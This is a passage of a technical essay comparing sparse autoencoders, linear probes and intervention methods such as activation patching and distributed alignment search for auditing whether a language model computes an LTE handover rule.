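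Many of the features tracked surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. Others were more abstract, including one that responded to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The features also tended to describe the board from the point of view of the player to move, as in the earlier work on Othello. The researchers therefore read activations only just before white's moves, where "mine" always means "white". If they had read activations before every move and still used detectors for black and white pieces, a perfect feature for "my piece is here" would have matched a given detector only on one player's turns. Although they learned the dictionary without labels, they still needed the right concepts to match its features.

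Results also depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with a similar number of active features. Their F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The paper cites a 2024 report in which Huben and colleagues found only nine of 180 board-state features in the same kind of model.

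Cao and colleagues then looked for violations of the game's rules, which is closer to an audit than reading the board. Without using labels, they measured how much the activation changed from one move to the next and compared illegal moves with legal ones. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best autoencoder. A probe trained on labeled examples of legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on its own test set. Decomposition made violations easier to detect, but training on labels helped much more.

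### What the LTE search found

Jiang and colleagues built 5,000 question-and-answer tasks from signalling logs recorded in field tests. The tasks involve extracting a value from the measurements, comparing measured quantities, or reasoning over several steps. They used 500 tasks to adapt Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They used another 3,500 to train the autoencoder and held out the remaining 1,000. Adaptation raised accuracy on the held-out tasks from 10.0% to 59.2%.

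The 15 concepts comprise:

- five bands of received signal power
- the neighbour being stronger than the serving cell
- event A3 triggered, and event A3 not triggered
- the handover procedure
- three mobility patterns built from these
- three deployment scenarios

The dictionary has 8,192 entries, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and 32 are active at a time. Jiang and colleagues trained it at eight layers, from the first to the last.

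At the first layer, 151 features aligned with at least one concept, and together they covered 12 of the 15 concepts, all but the deployment scenarios. These were about half of the active features, so only some 300 of the 8,192 entries were in use. If 32 of 300 fire at each position, the average feature fires at about one position in nine. Features that broad are likely to correlate with something in a library of common conditions.

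Too little training data may explain why so few entries were in use. Cao and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same size on 300 million tokens. The 3,500 LTE tasks would have to average about 85,000 tokens each to supply that many different tokens.

Jiang and colleagues found that 151 of 300 features aligned with at least one of 15 concepts, which is close to the number an uncorrected search would find by chance. At the 5% level, a feature unrelated to all 15 concepts has a 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54% chance of matching at least one of them. Chance alone would therefore produce about 160 aligned features, or somewhat fewer because the concepts overlap. The similarity may be a coincidence, since their test corrects for the number of features and concepts compared, and removing the aligned features did much more damage than removing random ones. But they do not name the test, the correction or the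 minimum strength of a match, and a run with shuffled labels would have settled the question with little extra work.

The aligned share stayed between 45% and 52% across the eight models that Jiang and colleagues examined, including two that answered fewer than one task in ten correctly. They conclude that the share does not measure competence. A model might represent the concepts and still fail, for instance because it gives its answers in the wrong form. That could partly explain why Qwen3-0.6B needed only 500 tasks to go from 10% to 59%. The simpler explanation for the steady share is that all eight models were given the same kind of text. Features for the numbers and words in a prompt will match the concepts whether or not the model can use them. An untrained copy of the model, like the one in the board-game work, would show how much of the 45% to 52% comes from the text alone.

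The accuracy figures come from one run with a fixed random seed. Another seed could change the adapted model, the autoencoder or both, so nobody knows whether a second run would again find about 151 features or cover the same 12 concepts.

### What a match at the first layer can mean

These features can represent only limited things because they are at the first layer, where the model has used attention and an MLP only once. To represent "the neighbour is stronger", the model would have to assemble two numbers from their digits and compare them within that layer. A rough comparison may be possible, but a feature that responds to a digit or a word is much easier to build.

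Such a feature might be enough for the five power bands, because the digits of a signal value largely determine its band. It would be misleading for the comparison. Suppose that half of the recorded scenarios have a serving signal of −100 dBm or weaker, and that the neighbour is stronger in 70% of those but only 20% of the others. A feature that detects whether the serving value has three digits would then match "the neighbour is stronger" with an AUROC of 0.75. Over 1,000 scenarios, this match would pass any correction for multiple comparisons, even though the feature doesn't compare the two signals.

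A flag or label printed in the prompt would be among the easiest things for a first-layer feature to match. No feature aligned with any of the three deployment scenarios, so the LTE prompts probably left out scenario labels such as "urban". We can't make a similar inference about the event flags, because the A3 and handover concepts did have aligned features.

Language models of this kind read from left to right. If the serving cell's value comes first in the prompt and the feature is already active there, the feature cannot represent a comparison with a neighbour that appears later. An auditor can test for this by recording activity at each position, but Jiang and colleagues do not report which positions they used.

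The auditor can also leave out positions where a match would mean little. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a study of how preference training changes models, excluded special tokens, early template positions, and positions where the same token recurs across many prompts. In LTE prompts, this would remove the fixed labels around each measurement but keep the measurements.

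Comparing layers would also help. If a feature for "the neighbour is stronger" appears only at a middle layer, and still matches that condition when the digits and flags no longer reveal the answer, the model has probably computed the comparison. Jiang and colleagues trained dictionaries at layers where such a feature could appear, but they report the number of aligned features only for the first.

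Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders in *Position*, arguing that they are powerful for discovering unknown concepts. But they say autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, where simpler methods have often beaten them. An auditor who has written a detector for event A3 already knows the concept, so the advantage they describe lies in the features that match no detector. These were half of the features in use in the LTE model's first layer.

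## The case for training a probe on the rule's labels

An auditor who has a detector for event A3 can fit a direction directly to the detector's labels, without using a dictionary. Jiang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 3,500 tasks. They could instead have used the detectors to label all of those tasks and trained a probe on the labels.

A probe also has more information available, because it uses the activation directly. An autoencoder computes its entries from the activation, so they can't contain any information about A3 that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. Peng and colleagues suggest this is one reason autoencoders do worse at detecting known concepts. It would also explain the board-game results, where linear probes beat every autoencoder. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap on artificial activations with features the researchers had specified.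 Probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

Some conditions in a rule occur so rarely that the logs contain only a handful of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of each. The added negatives had mixed effects when the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, and the model in the LTE audit, Qwen3-0.6B, was the smallest in the study.

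The auditor has to repeat the search whenever the model changes, and replacing a probe takes little effort. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used probe scores to train unwanted behaviour out of models. The original probe sometimes stopped working afterwards, but a newly fitted linear probe recovered the concept in most settings.

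### Three ways to find the direction

Let *h* be an activation and *y* its label, which is 1 if the A3 condition holds and 0 otherwise. A linear probe consists of a direction *w* and a threshold on the score *w*·*h*. There are three common ways to choose *w*.

The difference of means subtracts the average activation in the failing scenarios from the average in the others:

*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

Among directions of a given length, this one puts the two averages furthest apart. It ignores how widely each group spreads around its average.

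Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), and picks *w* and *b* to minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Ridge regression minimises the squared error instead:

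Σ (*w*·*h* + *b* − *y*)² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

It also works when *y* is a number, such as the neighbour's lead in dB. Setting *λ* to zero gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose a model with two slots produces the activations (6, 2) and (0, 2) in two scenarios where the A3 condition holds, and (5, 0) and (−1, 0) in two where it fails.

- The average is (3, 2) when the condition holds and (2, 0) when it fails.
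- The difference of means is therefore (1, 2).
- Along this direction, the first two activations score 6 + 4 = 10 and 0 + 4 = 4, and the other two score 5 and −1.

No threshold separates the two groups, because one of the failing scenarios scores 5 and one of the others scores only 4. The first slot causes the error, since it varies a lot within each group but hardly differs between them.

Ridge regression reduces the weight on a slot that varies a lot within the groups. With yes-or-no labels and slots that vary independently within the groups, it divides each entry of the difference of means by the slot's sum of squared deviations from the group averages, plus *λ*. Here that sum is 36 for the first slot and 0 for the second. With *λ* = 18, the weights are in the ratio 1/54 to 2/18, so the direction is (1, 6). Logistic regression with a very small penalty approaches (0, 1), the direction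 that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

| Method | Direction | Scores when A3 holds | Scores when A3 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 2) | 10, 4 | 5, −1 |
| Ridge regression, *λ* = 18 | (1, 6) | 18, 12 | 5, −1 |
| Logistic regression, tiny penalty | (0, 1) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

As *λ* grows, the ridge direction turns back towards the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along this whole range in three language models, using the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews as concepts. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Their penalties were close to the average variance within the groups, which corresponds to *λ* = 18 in the example. The directions that detected a concept best were not the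 ones that changed the model's behaviour most.

A probe with 1,024 weights can fit even random labels, so an auditor needs to regularise it. The usual way to choose the regularisation strength, *λ*, is to fit the probe at several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out scenarios.

### Layer, token position and pooling

A probe reads from a particular layer and token position, and a poor choice can make a concept look absent when the model represents it elsewhere. Trying every combination in a model with 28 layers and prompts of 200 tokens would take 5,600 probes per concept.

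The exact layer may matter less than the position. Sadeghi and Becker picked a layer a little before the middle of each model, and its average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best of ten layers. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two language models navigate small grids and trained probes to predict the next move from activations in the models' written reasoning. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but using selected positions instead of random ones raised it by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer. The researchers selected those positions without labels, by estimating from each activation how likely the model was to go on to produce words such as "left" or "up".

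Instead of picking one position, an auditor can pool over all of them. If *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, the main options are:

- the last token's score, *w*·*h* at the final position
- the mean of *w*·*h*ₜ over all tokens
- the maximum of *w*·*h*ₜ over all tokens
- attention pooling, Σ *a*ₜ(*v*·*h*ₜ), where training sets both *v* and a second direction *q*, and the weights *a*ₜ are larger for tokens with a high *q*·*h*ₜ and add up to 1

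Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, argue for using the maximum token score. Most tokens that people had labelled as belonging to a concept scored no higher than tokens from texts or images without it, but a few, which they call SuperActivators, scored far higher. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded, and lowering it let in more noise than signal. For autoencoder features, however, detection scores depended little on the threshold. On a set of argumentative essays, the maximum gave an F1 of 0.64, the mean 0.51 and the last token 0.42. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified attention head that reads a concept and writes it back, gaps between already high scores can grow faster than other gaps.

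Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite for truth and sentiment. In all three of their models, the last token separated the labels better than the maximum did. The kind of concept may explain the disagreement. An essay's claim or an expression of joy appears in particular words, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the whole text.

Event A3 is more like the second kind, because the model can evaluate the condition only after reading both signals and all the offsets. An auditor could start with the last token and then try pooling over the tokens after the final measurement.

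### Testing on combinations the probe has not seen

Testing a probe on new templates and new ranges of signal values shows whether it has learned the wording or the numbers in its training set. A probe can pass both tests and still fail when familiar conditions occur in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that this can happen whenever a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

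The earlier two-slot model illustrates the problem. It represents "the neighbour is stronger by the margin" as (0.6, 0.8), "the serving signal is weak" as (1, 0) and "the phone is moving fast" as (0, 1). A weak signal and a fast phone, both at strength 1, give the activation (1, 1). A stronger neighbour at strength 1.25 and a weak signal at strength 0.25 give (0.75, 1) + (0.25, 0), which is also (1, 1). The neighbour is stronger by the margin only in the second case, so no probe of any kind can label both cases correctly from the activation.

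If the training set contained no fast phones with weak signals, the probe's score would not reveal the gap. The auditor should therefore leave some combinations out of training and report the probe's results on them separately.

### Control tasks and sparse probing

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task itself instead of reading an answer that the network has already computed. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which replace the real labels with random but consistent ones. In an LTE version, a coin toss could decide that a serving signal of −95 always means "yes" and −96 always means "no". Nothing in the network's task requires it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them on new prompts with the same values must have memorised them.

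Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies. A probe that scores 94% on A3 and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 34 points. If it scored 90% on the control task, its result on A3 would be weak evidence that the network computes the condition. Linear probes usually memorise less than larger ones, but Dimofte and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on how complex a probe should be.

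Control tasks don't detect another way the probe can compute the rule when the network doesn't. Suppose an activation contains the neighbour's signal along one direction and the serving cell's along another. A linear probe can subtract the second from the first and use the margin as its threshold. It will match the A3 labels perfectly even if the network never compares the two cells. Varying the offsets doesn't help if the activation contains those too, because the A3 condition only adds and subtracts its terms, which a linear probe can also do.

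Sparse probing makes this harder by limiting the probe to a few units (neurons or dictionary entries). The auditor ranks the units by how much their average activity differs between the two groups of scenarios, keeps the top *k* and fits a probe to those alone. With *k* = 1, the probe cannot combine separate units for the two signals, so a single neuron that tracks A3 as the offsets vary is much better evidence that the network made the comparison.

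A large dictionary weakens this test because some of its entries will match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set key parts of autoencoders to random values and left them untrained. The best single entries in these autoencoders predicted concepts about as well as the best ones in fully trained autoencoders.

### The comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence entails another. Most of the tests used activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the main findings also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

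The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared them with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

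With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult settings, where a ready-made set of meaningful features might make up for poor data.

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain as an extra option |
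| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain as an extra option |
| Noisy labels | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | eight tasks with, for example, a new language or altered names | often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare a single SAE probe with logistic regression, because validation data with faulty labels or inputs from before the shift would be a poor guide for choosing the best method. One shifted task was to spot the phrase "living room". The best dictionary entry for it had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

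Such results depend on the strength of the baseline, as comparisons with pooling show. With only the last token as input, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, taking each entry's maximum over the whole prompt raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could use attention pooling.

A dictionary entry did have an advantage when the labels were wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels differed from the vote of three language models. On those sentences, one entry matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, although both had learned from the faulty labels. An auditor might use such disagreements to find errors in a detector.

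The main result still stands at the end of 2026. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) ran a new type of autoencoder on the same 113 datasets with the smaller Gemma-2-2B. It performed only marginally better than older types, a result they call consistent with the earlier finding. They also write that improved autoencoders have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but their experiments do not compare the new design with logistic regression on full activations. *SynthSAEBench* made that comparison on its artificial data, and the probes performed clearly better. However, Peng and colleagues mention growing evidence that autoencoders can compete on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

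### A probe always returns a direction

Defenders of the dictionary can reply that good prediction does not show that the network has the concept. The average activations of two groups of scenarios almost never coincide, so the difference of means almost always gives some direction, and the other two methods nearly always do too. In the LTE audit, the dictionary had no aligned feature for any of the three deployment scenarios, but a probe trained on the label "urban" would still have returned a direction. If urban logs happened to contain stronger signals, the probe might also have predicted held-out cases quite well by tracking signal strength.

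A high score doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction is reproducible. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports maze-solving networks in which several probes were 78 to 85% accurate but recovered unstable directions. This can happen even when a network has the concept, if it spreads the information over several dimensions and a probe can read it about equally well along many directions. The auditor would then not know which of those directions to remove in the verification step.

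These objections don't rule out probes, because an auditor can record "none found" unless a probe passes certain checks. The probe might have to beat its control task by a fixed margin, work on scenarios where signal strength no longer predicts the label, and give a similar direction when refitted on different scenarios. Dictionary features need most of the same checks, since a feature for signal strength could match "urban" just as well. Even a probe that passes every check may read information the model never uses, as with the birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues.

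The dictionary does make it easier to see what a match consists of. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared two probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe on autoencoder features was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but it put nearly all its weight on a handful of features, whereas the other spread small weights over thousands of slots. An auditor can look up the texts that activate each of those few features and may notice that one feature responds to signal strength. An auditor can also look up the texts that score highest on an ordinary probe, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this gives a single broad pattern instead of several parts to examine separately.

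## The case for searching by intervention

Probes and dictionary searches both rank candidates by how well they track the detector's labels. Only the later verification step tests whether those candidates affect a decision. On the third view, the search should rank parts of the network by their effect on decisions from the start, because an audit is about what decisions depend on.

An unused comparison of the two cells inside Model B could top a ranking based on labels, but a search by intervention would rank it last. A search by labels can also miss parts that matter, and verification cannot add them back. For example, a part of the network might settle only the closest handovers, where the neighbour's lead is within a decibel of the margin. It would be inactive in most scenarios and match the labels poorly.

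A probe also learns its own boundary between "holds" and "fails". Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that this boundary may not match how the model encodes and uses the property when it predicts the next word.

### Swapping one activation between two scenarios

The basic operation is a swap, also known as activation patching. In the matched pair from the worked example, the A3 condition holds with the neighbour at −91 dBm and fails with it at −93 dBm. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so each token position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

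The auditor also needs to measure how strongly the model favours a handover, usually with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. Here, the difference is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The following example of the swap uses invented scores.

1. Run the model on the prompt where A3 holds and store its activations. The score is 3, so the model answers "yes".
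2. Run it on the prompt where A3 fails. The score is −2, so the model answers "no".
3. Run the failing prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. The later layers compute from the new value, and the score is now 2.

The normalised effect expresses this change as a share of the original gap:

effect = (score after swap − failing score) / (holding score − failing score) = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

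An effect of 1 means the swap makes the model act as if A3 held, and 0 means the swap changes nothing. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses a similar formula and notes that scores can fall outside this range, because a swap can push the decision beyond its value in either original run.

Logits suit this purpose better than probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that most effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, raising the logit difference between "yes" and "no" from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" from 38% to 62%, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only three percentage points.

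The formula works only if the model answers the two prompts differently. Model B would answer "no" to both, because the serving signal is −95 each time, and the auditor could conclude from this alone that it ignores the neighbour. The LTE model answered 96% of handover tasks correctly, so most handover pairs should be usable. Across all tasks it was right 59% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would answer both prompts correctly in only about 35% of pairs.

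The auditor can also copy activations from the failing run into the holding run, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the model stores the outcome of the comparison in two places and answers "yes" if either indicates that A3 holds. Copying one of these values from the holding run into the failing run changes the answer to "yes", but copying one the other way leaves the answer unchanged, because the other place still indicates that A3 holds. A search that only copied from the failing run would therefore miss both places. Swaps in either direction can also mislead by creating activations the model would not normally produce, which *reward-lens* (2026) lists among the limits of patching.

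### Sweeping the whole model

The auditor turns the swap into a search by repeating it at every layer and position and ranking the swaps by their effect. With 28 layers and a prompt of 200 tokens, that makes 5,600 swaps per pair. A well-matched pair needs fewer. Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so every activation before the neighbour's value is the same in both runs, and swapping it does nothing. If that value comes at token 151, only 1,400 swaps remain.

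Some large effects in such a sweep are trivial. Swapping the neighbour's digits just after the model reads them is equivalent to changing the prompt, and swapping the last token after the last layer just copies the answer. The useful results come from the layers and positions in between, where the model turns the numbers into a decision.

Searching smaller parts takes far more computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons when the language model Chinchilla 70B reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron as separate at each position. Each would need its own run, and the auditor would have to average the results over many pairs.

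Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. A gradient lists how fast the decision score would change if each number in an activation changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every activation at once. The estimate for a swap is

estimated effect = (holding activation − failing activation) · gradient at the failing activation

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) in the run where the rule fails and (2.5, 3) in the run where it holds, and the gradient is (0.4, 1.5). The estimated change in the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.2, while the real swap in the earlier example changed it by 4. The method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair, however many parts the auditor examines. For 100 pairs, that is 300 passes, instead of the 560,000 swaps needed to cover all layers and positions.

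The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which is a poor assumption for a rule with a threshold. Imagine a model whose score follows a steep S-curve in the neighbour's lead, centred on the 3 dB margin:

score = 10 / (1 + e^−(lead − 3)) − 5

| Lead in the failing run | Lead in the holding run | Real change in score | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 5 dB | 8.8 | 0.03 |
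| 2 dB | 4 dB | 4.6 | 3.9 |

In the first pair, the failing scenario lies where the curve is flat, so the gradient is almost zero and the search would miss the part that carries the lead. Pairs close to the boundary avoid most of this error.

Kramár and colleagues found the same problem inside attention, where the weight on a token can be so close to 0 or 1 that small changes hardly affect it. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The estimate can also miss a part with two opposite effects that nearly cancel, because a small error in one of them can shrink the estimate towards zero. To catch these cases, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time. They then run real swaps on the parts with the highest estimates, and swap random groups of the remaining parts to bound the size of any missed effect.

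*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to curvature, the change in the gradient between the two activations, and uses it to flag unreliable estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead rely on many errors on a single prompt having the same sign. They run real swaps on a small, varied sample of neurons, shift all the untested estimates by the sample's median error, and spend the rest of the budget on the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this method cut the average error by 17 to 26% with 256 real swaps per layer, compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, it cut the error by 14 to 18% with swaps on only 1% of the neurons in each layer. But on Gemma both methods identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so an auditor who wants only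 a short list of the strongest neurons gains little from the correction.

Automated searches that build on swaps may return a different list each time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a search that removes the connections with the least effect and keeps the rest. They extracted 75 sets of connections from five small models on a token-copying task. The sets differed even between repeated runs under the same conditions, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the sets computed different things. An auditor can follow their suggestion and keep the connections that most runs select.

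### Writing the rule as a causal model

A large effect at some layer and position shows where the two runs differ in a way that matters, but not what the activation there represents. It might be the neighbour's signal, the outcome of the A3 comparison or the word "yes". Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a small causal model, a program whose intermediate steps an auditor can also overwrite. For event A3 it could be:

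- *N* = Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys
- *S* = Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off
- *V* is true if *N* > *S*, and false otherwise
- the answer is "yes" if *V* is true and "no" if it is false

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the auditor first proposes an algorithm, then looks for its variables in the network. To test a match, the auditor swaps a variable in the causal model, swaps the candidate part in the network, and checks whether the model and the network give the same answer.

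The choice of scenarios determines which variables the test can tell apart. Keep the hysteresis at 1 and the event offset at 2. In the base scenario, which receives the new value, the serving cell is at −95 and the neighbour at −100. The source scenario, which supplies it, has the two signals the other way round, so the neighbour leads by 5 dB and A3 holds. The causal model predicts the following answers for the base scenario:

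- Swapping *V* brings in "true", so the answer becomes "yes".
- Swapping *N* puts the neighbour at −95, level with the serving cell, so the answer stays "no".
- Swapping *S* puts the serving cell at −100, level with the neighbour, so the answer again stays "no".

If swapping an activation changes the network's answer to "yes", that activation carries more than one of the two signals, but it could carry the answer itself rather than *V*. To tell which it carries, the auditor can reword the question so that "no" means that A3 holds.

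Over many pairs, the result is the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the causal model's answer / all swaps

If the network and the causal model agree after 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 0.85. A part with no effect can still score well above zero, because the causal model often predicts that the answer will not change. The auditor should therefore report the score of a randomly chosen part alongside that of the part being tested.

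In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test for a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be true. They wrote its algorithm as a program and required the network's output to stay the same almost always when a step of the program replaces the matching part of the network. They required the same when the program replaces everything up to that point, because small errors in separate steps can add up. In an A3 audit, a detector would compute *V*, and the auditor would write the corresponding activation into the network.

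### Learning which direction to swap

Swapping a whole activation transfers everything in it, and the live check needs a specific feature to read. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns the direction to swap. If *b* is the base activation, *s* the source activation and *w* a direction of length 1, the new activation is

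*b*′ = *b* + (*w*·*s* − *w*·*b*) *w*

This intervention gives the base activation the source's reading along *w* and leaves everything perpendicular to *w* unchanged. For example, along the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the two-slot model, the base activation (2.5, −1.5) has a reading of 0.3 and the source activation (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0. Adding the difference of 1.7 along that direction gives (2.5, −1.5) + 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.52, −0.14), which also has a reading of 2.0.

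DAS starts from a random *w* and adjusts it to minimise

loss = −Σ log *p*(answer the causal model predicts after the swap)

Here *p* is the probability the network gives to that answer after the same swap, and the sum runs over many pairs of scenarios. The network's weights stay fixed. When a variable needs more than one dimension, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps the first few rotated slots. DAS can find different directions from a probe because it learns to change the network's answers, while a probe learns to predict labels from activations.

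Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found two sets of directions, one for each pair, with an interchange accuracy of 1.00, while a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. These scores come from the swaps that DAS trained on, so they show that such directions exist but not how well the directions generalise.

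In their second experiment, on the language model BERT, DAS seemed to find the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", again with an accuracy of 1.00. But a further search inside those 256 dimensions split them almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words side by side, and swapping both together had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. Dimensions that hold both cells' signals would likewise pass the test with exchanged signals, so an A3 auditor should check whether the dimensions found for *V* split into one part for each cell.

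Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to event A3 in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap to compare four causal models. All four give the correct answer for every price, so output tests could not distinguish them.

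| Variable in the causal model | Best interchange accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The model therefore seems to check each boundary separately. Wu and colleagues also learned a rotation with the bounds fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it unchanged with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Its accuracy was 0.94 with the first bounds and 0.95 with the second, as one would expect if the swapped dimensions carried only the outcome of the check. An auditor could test A3 the same way, by learning the direction with one event offset and testing it with another.

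This kind of transfer test matters because DAS is very flexible. Its rotation in Alpaca has 16.8 million adjustable parameters. On an untrained network of the same design, some rotations scored 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on the transfer tests. Wu and colleagues point out that when DAS finds nothing, the network may still encode the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, or may follow an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

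### MechaRule

DAS needs a causal model before it can start. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present MechaRule, a tool that finds influential neurons and then works out a rule for each. They tested it on arithmetic prompts with numbers up to 299 and the four basic operations.

1. A language model compares right and wrong answers and proposes yes-or-no conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Another program combines these into rules that predict when the tested model succeeds. In an A3 audit, the detector could supply this rule.
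2. Gradient estimates shortlist the neurons, which here are the slots of each MLP's output. For Qwen2-1.5B the shortlist had 43,008 neurons. That is every such slot in its 28 layers of 1,536, so the filter excluded nothing.
3. Contrastive hierarchical ablation replaces a whole group of neurons in one layer with their average values and counts how many answers change. It counts separately for prompts that match the rule and prompts that do not, and uses the higher rate. If that rate is confidently below 20%, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half, continuing until it reaches single neurons.
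4. For each neuron that remains, the tool records which answers change when it removes that neuron alone, and learns a rule that predicts them.

If only one of 1,024 neurons matters, repeatedly halving the group to find it takes 21 tests instead of 1,024. This works as long as removing a group that contains an influential neuron has a large effect. If other neurons in the group cancel the effect, the search discards the influential neuron along with the rest of the group.

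Sovrano and colleagues scored each neuron's rule by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. They counted rules that scored at least 0.70.

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Neurons found | Rule reaches 0.70 on held-out prompts | Rule reaches 0.70 on all eligible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
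| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

The number of neurons with a reliable description depends on the scoring, since the two counts of good rules differ widely. In all three models, every correct answer depended on at least one of these neurons, in that removing the neuron made the answer wrong. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if forty neurons each changed a random 20% of answers, 99.99% of answers would be changed by at least one of them.

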